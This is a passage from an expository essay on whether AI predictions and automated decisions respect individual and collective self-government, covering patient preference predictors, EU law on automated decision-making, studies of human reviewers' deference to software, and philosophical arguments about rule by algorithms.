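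That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people want resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time without using any information about individuals. The comparison with partners is more informative. But accurately predicting choices about resuscitation doesn't show that a program could do the same in a case like S's, where the question is whether to continue tube feeding.

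Language models have done about as well on more varied choices. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted these choices with 70.5 per cent accuracy on average. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. Reed and Ozdemir's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a test of GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost. The researchers derived the test's 50 synthetic patients from real patients' choices.

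A model may also learn little from a person's past decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney. The models hardly got better at predicting that person's other decisions, but a small neural network trained on the same examples was right 82 per cent of the time. Earp and colleagues want to retrain a language model rather than just show it examples, so this result doesn't refute their proposal. But it is a reason not to assume that a model given someone's writing has learned how she decides.

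The highest figure, 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an AI agent, comes from a very small study. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people aged over 40 to train the agent to decide about resuscitation for them. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing at the bedside. However, participants had just told the agent what they preferred, so the result suggests that it could apply recent instructions, but not that it could infer a view someone had never stated.

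These studies count a prediction as correct if it matches what the person says. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, think a predictor should instead aim for the treatment that best fits the patient's values. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles stopped him from agreeing to intravenous drugs while he was well. They think doctors should not withhold the drugs because of this fear once he is incapacitated. But if he had refused the drugs in a survey, a test that used his answers would count a program's recommendation to give them as an error. To test the program fairly, somebody would first have to decide which of the patient's answers expressed his values and which expressed his fear.

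### Matching a choice and making one

Suppose a woman signed a form refusing a ventilator, and a program with an excellent record puts the probability that she would now want one at 90 per cent. If the form were only evidence of what she prefers, the prediction might outweigh it. Most people would say doctors should follow the form, because she has already decided. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, wrote that such documents are "performative, not merely evidentiary". By signing, she exercised her self-government, which a prediction cannot do for her.

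Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues on similar grounds that delivering the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting autonomy. He would justify predictors by other benefits, such as honouring the patient's identity and relieving her relatives. A talk at the conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) made the related criticism that autonomy is valuable partly because people sort through their own preferences, not only because they satisfy them. Frankfurt would agree, because even if a program predicts which of her desires a patient would have endorsed, she hasn't endorsed them.

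Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, who defended the population version in 2022, reply that an incapacitated patient can't make the decision, so a program can't take it from her. They think her life can still go more or less as she wanted, and that helping to bring this about is another way to respect her autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, calls these two ideas sovereignty and authenticity. If autonomy means sovereignty, or making one's own decisions, neither a prediction nor asking her husband helps S. An accurate prediction does help if autonomy means authenticity, or having decisions fit her values.

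This is a strong reply to anyone who would leave the decision to S's relatives, since they can't make her choice for her either. But it doesn't show that she governs herself when they guess correctly. Earp and colleagues have since accepted that respect for autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and they rank a patient's explicit instructions above any prediction.

### Reasons and statistics

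A program may reach the right answer by using facts that the patient would not count as reasons. Suppose an observant Catholic would consider her faith when deciding whether to accept life support, but not her age. The program may use both. The philosopher Stephen John thinks this fails to respect her autonomy. Starke and Jox, who helped to build the Swiss prototype in 2025, objected to the personalised version too in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024). They argued that a language model can't understand the personal reasoning behind a preference as someone who has shared the patient's life might.

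Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler answer that the program treats her age as evidence of her preference, not as a reason for the treatment. Being born in the American Midwest might help predict that someone would refuse aggressive treatment without being their reason for refusing it. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives don't always know the reasons either. It is useful to know that a grandfather would not want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why.

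Reasons matter more when a known preference doesn't clearly cover the case. The grandfather's family can't tell what he would want if his chance were 40 per cent, just as the woman who gave up meat on her friend's word didn't know whether to give up oysters. Earp and colleagues suggest that a personalised predictor could help by citing evidence. For example, it might find an email a man wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. His relatives could then judge whether he meant it or was only trying to comfort his friend.

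The population version also faces an objection made against risk scores, that it judges people by what others like them do. Nathaniel Sharadin compares it to a legal puzzle in which a blue bus kills a man and one company owns 99 per cent of the town's blue buses. Many legal scholars think this figure alone can't make the company liable, because it contains nothing about how the company behaved. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that a court needs good enough evidence to overturn a presumption in the defendant's favour, whereas there is no such presumption when neither treatment is clearly better for a patient. If the patient has no relatives and left no instructions, statistics about similar people may be the only guide to her wishes.

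Their reply is convincing for a patient like that, and the program is also meant to benefit her, whereas a verdict against the company would penalise it. The reply is weaker for people whose views are unusual for their group or whose group is missing from the data, which may happen to migrants, according to the survey of German doctors.

### Wanting a say in how others decide

Some people care about who decides for them, or how, as well as which treatment they get. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) imagines Adam, who has not spoken to his mother for years and strongly wants her to have no say in his medical care. Adam has a severe brain haemorrhage, and his mother is the only relative who correctly believes that he would refuse life support. If doctors respect his wish to exclude her, they will keep him alive against his wish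 to refuse life support. Mainz sees no principled reason to put the wish about treatment first.

The same may be true of people who don't want a program to predict their preferences, about 15 per cent of those asked in one study. Relatives correctly predict what a patient wants in about 67 cases out of 100, and the best Swiss model did so in about 71. If both figures held for the same patients, using the model by default would give 4 more people in every 100 the treatment they wanted, but it would also decide for about 15 by a method they had rejected. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler cite evidence that most patients care more about the treatment than about the method, which makes the predictor easier to defend for most people but not for those who reject it.

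A hospital could use the program to predict whether a patient would have wanted it used. But he might object to that use too, and predicting whether he would object raises the same problem. Earp and colleagues would let people say in advance whether they want a predictor and which data it may use. This stops the regress because nobody has to predict the decision of a patient who has already given permission. But people who haven't written instructions about their treatment probably won't have written any about the predictor either.

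For those people, Mainz's objection applies to every method except ignoring their preferences altogether. He recognises this and recommends continuing to use the predictor while looking for better ways to take such wishes seriously.

### When someone could simply ask

Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind have simulated people who can still speak for themselves. According to Earp and colleagues' 2026 article, the researchers used interviews with 1,052 people to build a copy of each one. The copies matched people's answers to a social survey about 85 per cent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Because that figure is relative to people's own consistency, if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the copies would have matched about 68 per cent of them (0.85 × 0.80). That would be close to the accuracy of relatives' predictions, though the questions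 are different.

A researcher who uses such copies to estimate public opinion doesn't make anyone's choice for them. It would be different if a council asked the copies about closing a library and then told residents that they had been consulted. The residents might have changed their minds after hearing one another's arguments, and some may have had no opinion to predict until someone asked them.

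Predicting someone's choice, even perfectly, doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. Suppose a shop correctly predicts that a woman will buy a certain pair of shoes tomorrow, so it charges her card today and posts them to her. She gets the shoes she would have chosen at the price she would have paid, but the shop has taken her money without her consent. If she had instead told an AI agent to buy her walking shoes for under eighty pounds, the purchase would be her own act because she authorised it, even if the agent picked a pair she liked less. The conditions for autonomous delegation would apply, including that she can take the decision back.

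Voting is similar. If a woman is abroad on election day and tells her brother how to cast her vote, she has made the choice and he only delivers it. If a digital copy of her instead casts the vote for the candidate it predicts she would support, nobody has made that choice, however accurate the copy is. She could authorise the copy beforehand, if the law allowed it, but she would then be delegating her political judgement as well as the task of casting the vote.

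The case for using predictors with incapacitated patients depends on nobody being able to ask them what they want. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the possibility that doctors might one day use predictors to overrule patients who can decide for themselves, though it doesn't advocate this. The man with a fear of needles shows why this would be dangerous. His doctors have some reason to look past his fear to his other values when he is unconscious, but if he is awake and refuses the drug, he is exercising his right to decide, even if he is frightened. One of Kant's guardians could justify almost any treatment by claiming to know a patient's deeper values better than the patient does. The man's doctor could still show him the prediction and ask whether he is sure.

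A prediction can also serve as a draft of a decision. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a predictor draft a person's advance directive (instructions for future care) for them to correct and approve. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore to build a "co-pilot" that shows which values lie behind each suggestion and points out inconsistencies. A person who reads the draft and changes what they disagree with before signing makes the instructions their own, but if they sign without reading, the instructions are still mostly a prediction.

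Funer and Hempeler want more investment in tools that help people plan, because explicit instructions are better evidence and an act of self-government. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of encouraging people to plan have had little success, and that a review found no evidence that planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Even with better planning tools, some people would have no one to interpret their instructions. Six of the 15 participants in Sim and colleagues' study could not name a person they would trust to decide for them.

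## Do legal rights against automated decisions protect self-government?

Legal rights against automated decisions protect self-government when they let a person find out why a decision went against her and get it changed. They protect it much less when they only require an official to approve the software's output. European law has combined both kinds of right since the 1970s, partly because its drafters worried about two different people.

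### The person judged and the official who judges

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. The text adopted by the Sénat, parliament's upper house, opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

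Article 2 of the law forbade courts to base any decision that assesses someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. When parliament revised the law in 2018, *Amendement No CL104* (Forteza, 2018) proposed keeping the stricter rule for courts, and the committee agreed. Under that rule, a French judge could not have based Eric Loomis's sentence on his COMPAS score, even in part.

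The rule for courts applies even if the profile makes the defendant look harmless and he wants the judge to use it. It therefore protects the judge's own judgement more than the defendant's control over his life. Article 3, by contrast, gives the defendant a power he can use or ignore.

Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted a similar rule. It gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluates, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave traced the drafters' reasons in *Minding the Machine* (2001). In 1990 the European Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them. It feared that powerful institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow" alone, leaving her no way to influence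 the decision. In 1992 it added that software output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate his responsibilities.

The 1990 reason concerns the autonomy of the person judged, while the 1992 reason concerns cognitive heteronomy in the official, who relies on the automated system's output instead of his own judgment.

A rule can serve the official who decides a case and fail the applicant, or the reverse. Suppose a housing officer at one council studies every file carefully and judges each case herself, without looking at a score, but refuses to hear from applicants. Another council lets software decide every application, tells each applicant which facts counted, and reverses the decision if she shows that one of them is false. Officials don't judge most of the second council's cases, but its applicants have more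 influence. A simple ban on automated decisions would forbid the second council's system and allow the first's.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

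The consent exception makes sense only if the right belongs to the person judged, because her consent would be irrelevant to a rule meant to stop officials from handing off their decisions. Consent protects her only if she can realistically refuse, which she can't if every landlord in town uses the same screening software. The contract exception has less to do with self-government than with the cost of having employees decide millions of applications.

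Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to escape it by having a clerk confirm every result. If this worked, the applicant would lose her right to contest the decision, even if the clerk never disagreed with the software. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

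### When a credit score is the decision

In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the rule. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court called OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

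If SCHUFA had been right that only the lender made the decision, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender would not have owed one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

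The test in *SCHUFA* is what settles the outcome, not whether a human takes part somewhere in the process. That is also the right test for self-government. But the court didn't define how strongly a decision must draw on a score. Suppose a bank's clerks refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. They may be following the score, or they may be reaching the same conclusion from the same history of unpaid bills. The refusal rate alone can't show which. One would need to know what the clerks would have decided without the score.

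The ruling protects applicants more than clerks. It makes the agency answerable for a decision that the clerk has in effect handed to it, but it does not require the clerk to resume exercising independent judgment. If the agency can rely on one of the exceptions, the automated decision remains lawful.

### What a company has to explain

A person can't contest a decision effectively without knowing what to contest. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the same court decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth ten euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which found that CK was not creditworthy. The Austrian authorities ordered the agency to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Years of dispute followed over whether it had done so.

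The court held that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation isn't enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

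Vaassen's argument about planning supports the same kind of explanation. A customer who learns that she was refused the contract because of two late payments, and would have got it with only one, knows what to check and what to change. The judges wanted only to ensure that people could use their rights to be heard and to contest a decision, but an explanation that helps someone appeal will often help them plan too.

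Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they can't decide for themselves to withhold the information. They must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests case by case. Austrian law normally denied people access if it would reveal a business secret, and the court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR. The customer may still never see the information herself. She then depends on a judge to examine it, which is a form of deference, though to someone with no stake in the answer.

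### Where the rules stand in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also widen the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. On a strict reading of the current law, an automated decision meets that test only if a person could not practicably make it. Under the proposal, a lender could automate the decision even if an employee could make it just as well.

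EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The first draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the changes, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. By May, the changes had partly returned. A compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) restored the wording of a right and kept the safeguards, but according to its preamble, the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing".

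This change would damage the 1992 purpose of the rule more than the 1990 one. An applicant could still demand human intervention and contest the result, but no official would have to judge her case unless she asked. People who don't know their rights, or are too busy to use them, would get only the software's decision.

None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 still applies. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not settled its position by then and faced more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament has a position.

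The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, adds three protections that are at different stages. Its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if this impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty.

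Most of this definition is about autonomy, but the Act prohibits undermining a person's self-government only when doing so causes harm. An advertiser that used signs of distress to sell a teenager dangerous diet pills might well break the law. A video app that used the same signs to keep her watching for another hour probably would not, even if she would reject the influence on reflection.

The rules on human oversight don't apply yet. They will require companies to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring, so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which worried the Commission in 1992. An EU law published in July 2026 postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital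 Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). High-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys have until August 2028.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects her. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't require that the decision be solely automated, so it could help someone whose case a clerk approved without thinking. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in a section on remedies, which the July law did not postpone, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

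### Work that someone else organises

Labour law is one of the few fields whose vocabulary includes the contrast between autonomy and heteronomy. Italian law has long distinguished autonomous workers, such as plumbers, from subordinate employees, who work under an employer's direction (*eterodirezione*). In 2015 Italy extended the protections of employment to hetero-organised workers, whose personal and continuous work a client organises but does not fully direct. A 2019 amendment made clear that this category includes people whose work is organised through a digital platform.

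Riders for the delivery company Foodora went to court in Turin over whether they were entitled to employees' protections. They chose which shifts to volunteer for, and no manager could order them to work. The first court rejected their claims in 2018 because of this freedom. An appeal court disagreed in 2019, and in January 2020 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed that the riders were entitled to those protections. It reasoned that the riders were autonomous when they decided whether to accept work, but that the platform and its app largely determined how they did the work once they had accepted it.

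Freely choosing to enter an arrangement doesn't make everything that follows self-government. The man who sells himself into slavery is an extreme example. But Italian law doesn't treat hetero-organised work as a wrong. Most office workers also follow a schedule that someone else sets, and many are happy to. The law leaves the company free to organise the work and gives the worker pay, holidays and other protections to compensate for the loss of independence, without trying to restore it.

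Riders can also have complaints that are not mainly about independence. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders discriminated against them. Riders who cancelled a shift late lost priority in choosing future shifts, whether they had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. The court objected that the system treated these different reasons alike, and the same objection would have applied to a human manager using that rule.

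The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers both sorts of complaint. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires them to presume that a platform employs its workers if the facts indicate direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and then request a review, and the platform must answer that request within two weeks.

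Uber's dispute with its drivers shows why a requirement that humans make decisions needs more detail. Several drivers lost their accounts after the company's software flagged possible fraud. Uber replied that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court largely accepted this. In 2023 the court of appeal found that the reviewers had played little more than a symbolic role in several of the deactivations, and nobody had given the drivers a proper hearing.

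The drivers had relied on their right to see the data Uber held about them. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Digital Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights. A worker who can't get her records will struggle to prove that a reviewer ignored them.

### Do reviewers correct the software?

All these laws depend on human review making a difference. In 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

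A low rate of changes doesn't by itself prove that clerks had stopped thinking, because they should rarely overrule a program that is rarely wrong. But suppose this program put 5 per cent of people in the wrong group. It would make 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and 442 of them would remain even if every change the clerks made was correct. The clerks could have caught most of the mistakes only if the program's error rate was below about 1.2 per cent, which is implausible for a short questionnaire about people's prospects of work.

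Experiments can measure deference more directly, because researchers know which outputs are wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of its suggestions wrong on purpose. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion they saw:

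| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment was small, and radiologists who work with a real system for months might learn where it fails. But a busy clerk with less training seems unlikely to do better.

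However, people may not defer to software more than to other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the largest of which used civil servants. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others received the same prediction from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made them more alert to such bias.

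Human reviewers can also guard against software errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score and decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault once caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score.

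In Kentucky, the problem was that judges often overrode the recommendations that came with risk scores. Since 2011, the state has required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that about 90 per cent of defendants would have been released immediately without paying bail if judges had followed the recommendations. Judges released 29 per cent in this way at the first decision. Releases rose at first, but the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score.

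The Kentucky judges made their own decisions instead of deferring to a machine. The Commission wanted to protect this independence in 1992, but many defendants stayed in jail because the judges exercised it. A rule that preserves an official's self-government can therefore leave the person he judges worse off and no freer to influence him.

### What review is for

Ben Green, an American researcher on government technology, examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and Green argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed this.

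His second objection is that such policies make matters worse. An agency can buy a system it knows is flawed and reassure the public that an official will check each result. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a mistake that managers and developers built in. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject their case.

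This is a convincing argument against treating human review as a cure for bad software, but it assumes that reviewers are there to catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a person in an automated process may have, and correcting errors is only one of them. Others include justifying the decision, treating the people concerned with dignity, and taking responsibility.

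A hearing can improve decisions even if the reviewer is poor at spotting errors on her own, because it brings in new information. The building manager who turned down Mikhail Arroyo had nothing to compare with the screening report. Mikhail's mother could have told a reviewer that her son had no convictions and could no longer walk or speak. Allegheny's staff did well for a similar reason. A clerk who checks every output against the same file the software used is much less able to find errors than one who hears from the person affected. Green's evidence mostly concerns reviewers who don't hear from that person, so it is weaker against a right to contest a decision than against a requirement that a human approve it.

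A hearing also serves the interest that the Commission identified in 1990, as long as it can change the outcome. But people can value a hearing even when it has no effect. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), some students could give their opinion before the researchers set them a target for a task, some only after the target was fixed, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A company could therefore satisfy its customers with an appeals process that never reverses a decision. Regulators should check how often appeals succeed, and on what grounds, before relying on customers' satisfaction.

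The argument about responsibility faces a similar difficulty. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls, after the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash. An employee who has forty seconds for each case, and whose manager questions every override, can sign her name to a decision without being able to answer for it. The Platform Work Directive addresses this better than Article 22 because it requires platforms to give overseers the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protects those overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing so.

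## Can a society govern itself if machines make its decisions?

A society can govern itself while machines make many of its decisions, as long as its members choose the aims, can judge the results and can take the decisions back. These conditions are much less certain to hold if machines make most of the decisions. An individual's right to contest a decision is not enough for a society to govern itself. A tenant who wins an appeal against a decision by the council's housing software corrects that decision, but the appeal gives her no say in whether the council should use the software or whom it should house first.

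### Castoriadis on societies that make their own laws

The Greek philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis (1922–1997) thought that every society creates its own laws and customs, but that most don't recognise this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cornelius Castoriadis*, he called a society heteronomous if it can't question its norms or believes that they come from God, nature, history or its ancestors. Members of an autonomous society know that they made their laws and keep asking whether the laws are good. Castoriadis thought institutions of this kind had appeared only twice, in Athens in the fifth century BC and in Western Europe during the Enlightenment. He didn't treat either as a model to copy, and he noted that Athens excluded women.

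Kant thought that autonomous people follow a universal law that never changes. Castoriadis thought that no such law exists, so people have to keep deliberating about their ends as well as their means. He also held that, besides good will, people need public institutions where they can find out what the laws are and challenge them.

His distinction can apply to software. Suppose two towns use the same program to allocate school places. In one, councillors decided after a public debate that living near a school should count for more than having a sibling there, and they review the decision every year. In the other, officials tell parents who complain that the computer worked out the places, and nobody remembers who chose the weights. The program might produce the same allocations in both towns, but only the second is heteronomous in Castoriadis's sense, because its residents treat somebody's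 choice as a fact that nobody can change. On this view, autonomy depends on whether people recognise the choice as theirs and can revise it, not on whether a machine does the calculation.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that Castoriadis could justify valuing one society's outlook over another's. If societies invent all their values, autonomy seems to be one more invention. A defender could reply that people who question their norms can at least discover mistakes, whereas the second town can't correct a bad weighting if nobody there recognizes it as a weighting. But this reply depends on autonomy giving better results, so it wouldn't persuade someone who believes the machine makes fewer mistakes than the residents.

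Free societies may also give up their autonomy willingly. Fabri (2026), in *The End of Democracy*, finds tensions in Castoriadis's theory between autonomy and enjoyment and between autonomy and mastery. Self-government takes time that people could spend enjoying themselves, and people who want control over the world may care more about getting it than about who exercises it. Software that ran public services well would appeal both to the wish for enjoyment and to the wish for control.

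### Berry on algorithms and public reason

David M. Berry's *The heteronomy of algorithms* (2017) starts from Kant's idea of the public use of reason, in which people address their criticisms to the reading public. The chapter appeared in Mabi, Plantin and Monnoyer-Smith's French collection *Ouvrir, partager, réutiliser*. Some of its notes cite web pages that Berry consulted in December 2013, so he probably began it several years before publication, long before chatbots became popular.

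Berry raises "replacing the autonomy of reason with the heteronomy of algorithms" as a possibility, in a sentence that begins with "if", without claiming that algorithms have already displaced the public use of reason. He goes on to argue that citizens must complement the public use of reason with skills for using and criticising software.

They need these skills, he thinks, because software shapes public debate before anyone joins it. Programs select and format what people read, and companies design them to keep users passive and entertained. People applying for a job or a college class often have to use an online form that reflects its designers' assumptions about things like gender or race. The law sometimes forbids people to examine how software works. Kant's officer could obey orders on duty and publish his objections afterwards. If a ranking program decides how many people see those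 objections, he may lose most of his readers even though he still has the right to publish.

Berry's remedy is "digital *Bildung*", from the German word for an education that forms the whole person. It includes "iteracy", the ability to read and write code. Iteracy would help people understand a program whose rules a person wrote, but the code of a neural network reveals little about its decisions, which depend on a huge number of values set during training. Someone who wants to know whether a benefits program is fair may learn more from figures on whom it refuses. Berry also wants people to understand data and models, which would help them interpret such figures. They would still need an institution with the power to obtain the figures, which education alone can't provide.

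### Good decisions that nobody can follow

Some automated decisions might be impossible for anyone to understand. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argued that this threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even good ones. "Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner examines the argument in *Why not Rule by Algorithms?*, part of the journal issue *Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky (2019).

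Danaher starts from the principle that a public decision has authority only if it rests on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Suppose a program sets tax rates and not even its makers can find out why it set them as it did. Citizens can then reasonably suspect that the rates rest on reasons they would reject. They cannot check whether they are right, and in Danaher's view this is enough to deprive the decision of authority. He doubts that people could resist such systems or adapt to them without sacrificing other things they value.

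Vaassen objected to opaque systems because people can't plan around them. Danaher's objection concerns what entitles a government to demand obedience, so it would remain even if nobody needed to plan.

### Kapelner on rule by algorithms

Kapelner imagines an extreme case to find out what would be wrong with such a government. People hand over more and more tasks until algorithms handle all legislation and administration, and perhaps the courts, without human supervision. He assumes that the algorithms decide much better than people would, that they don't add up to a single mind with wishes of its own, and that they are too independent to be tools of their makers. In his scenario, constitutional safeguards still protect basic rights. He doesn't expect any of this to happen soon.

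One might object that algorithms couldn't choose a society's goals, because people would have to supply the values. Kapelner replies that politicians also get their values from parents and teachers, and we still say they make their own decisions. One might also object that political decisions can't be better or worse, only more or less popular. He answers that Nazi Germany's goals were clearly worse than many alternatives.

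Danaher modelled his argument on the American philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Experts may share biases that nobody has detected, perhaps because most of them come from wealthy families. Reasonable people can disagree about whether this risk outweighs the experts' knowledge, so good results cannot justify the experts' rule to everyone.

Kapelner thinks this argument fails against algorithms. Reasonable people can also doubt that democracy gives the best results, yet nobody thinks this makes democracy illegitimate. In his view, such doubts are decisive only when some people rule over others, because the rulers must then justify treating their equals as subordinates. Algorithms are not people, so nobody ruled by them has to submit to another person's private will.

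Kapelner's own objection to rule by algorithms is that citizens would be unfree. He imagines that a scientist puts a chip in his brain and never thinks of him again. Whenever he would make a decision about his career, the chip switches off his deliberation and picks an option at random. Nobody else chooses his career, not even the scientist, but he has clearly lost some freedom because his own will no longer counts. Kapelner argues that citizens ruled by algorithms would be in a similar position, because their wishes about how to live together would have no effect. Good government would not make up for this, and he thinks people shouldn't give up this kind of freedom for efficiency.

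The comparison needs adjusting because people normally have a lot of influence over their own careers, while one voter among forty million has almost no effect on the law, even in a democracy. The difference between democracy and rule by algorithms has to be collective. In a democracy, the law can change if enough people change their minds, but under rule by algorithms it would stay the same even if everyone did.

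Kapelner also distinguishes the citizens' position from a natural limit, such as being unable to breathe in space, because they could change the whole arrangement with a major effort. But if they could end the algorithms' rule with an ordinary vote, their wishes would count, and they would only have delegated the decisions. His objection is much stronger if they would need a revolution.

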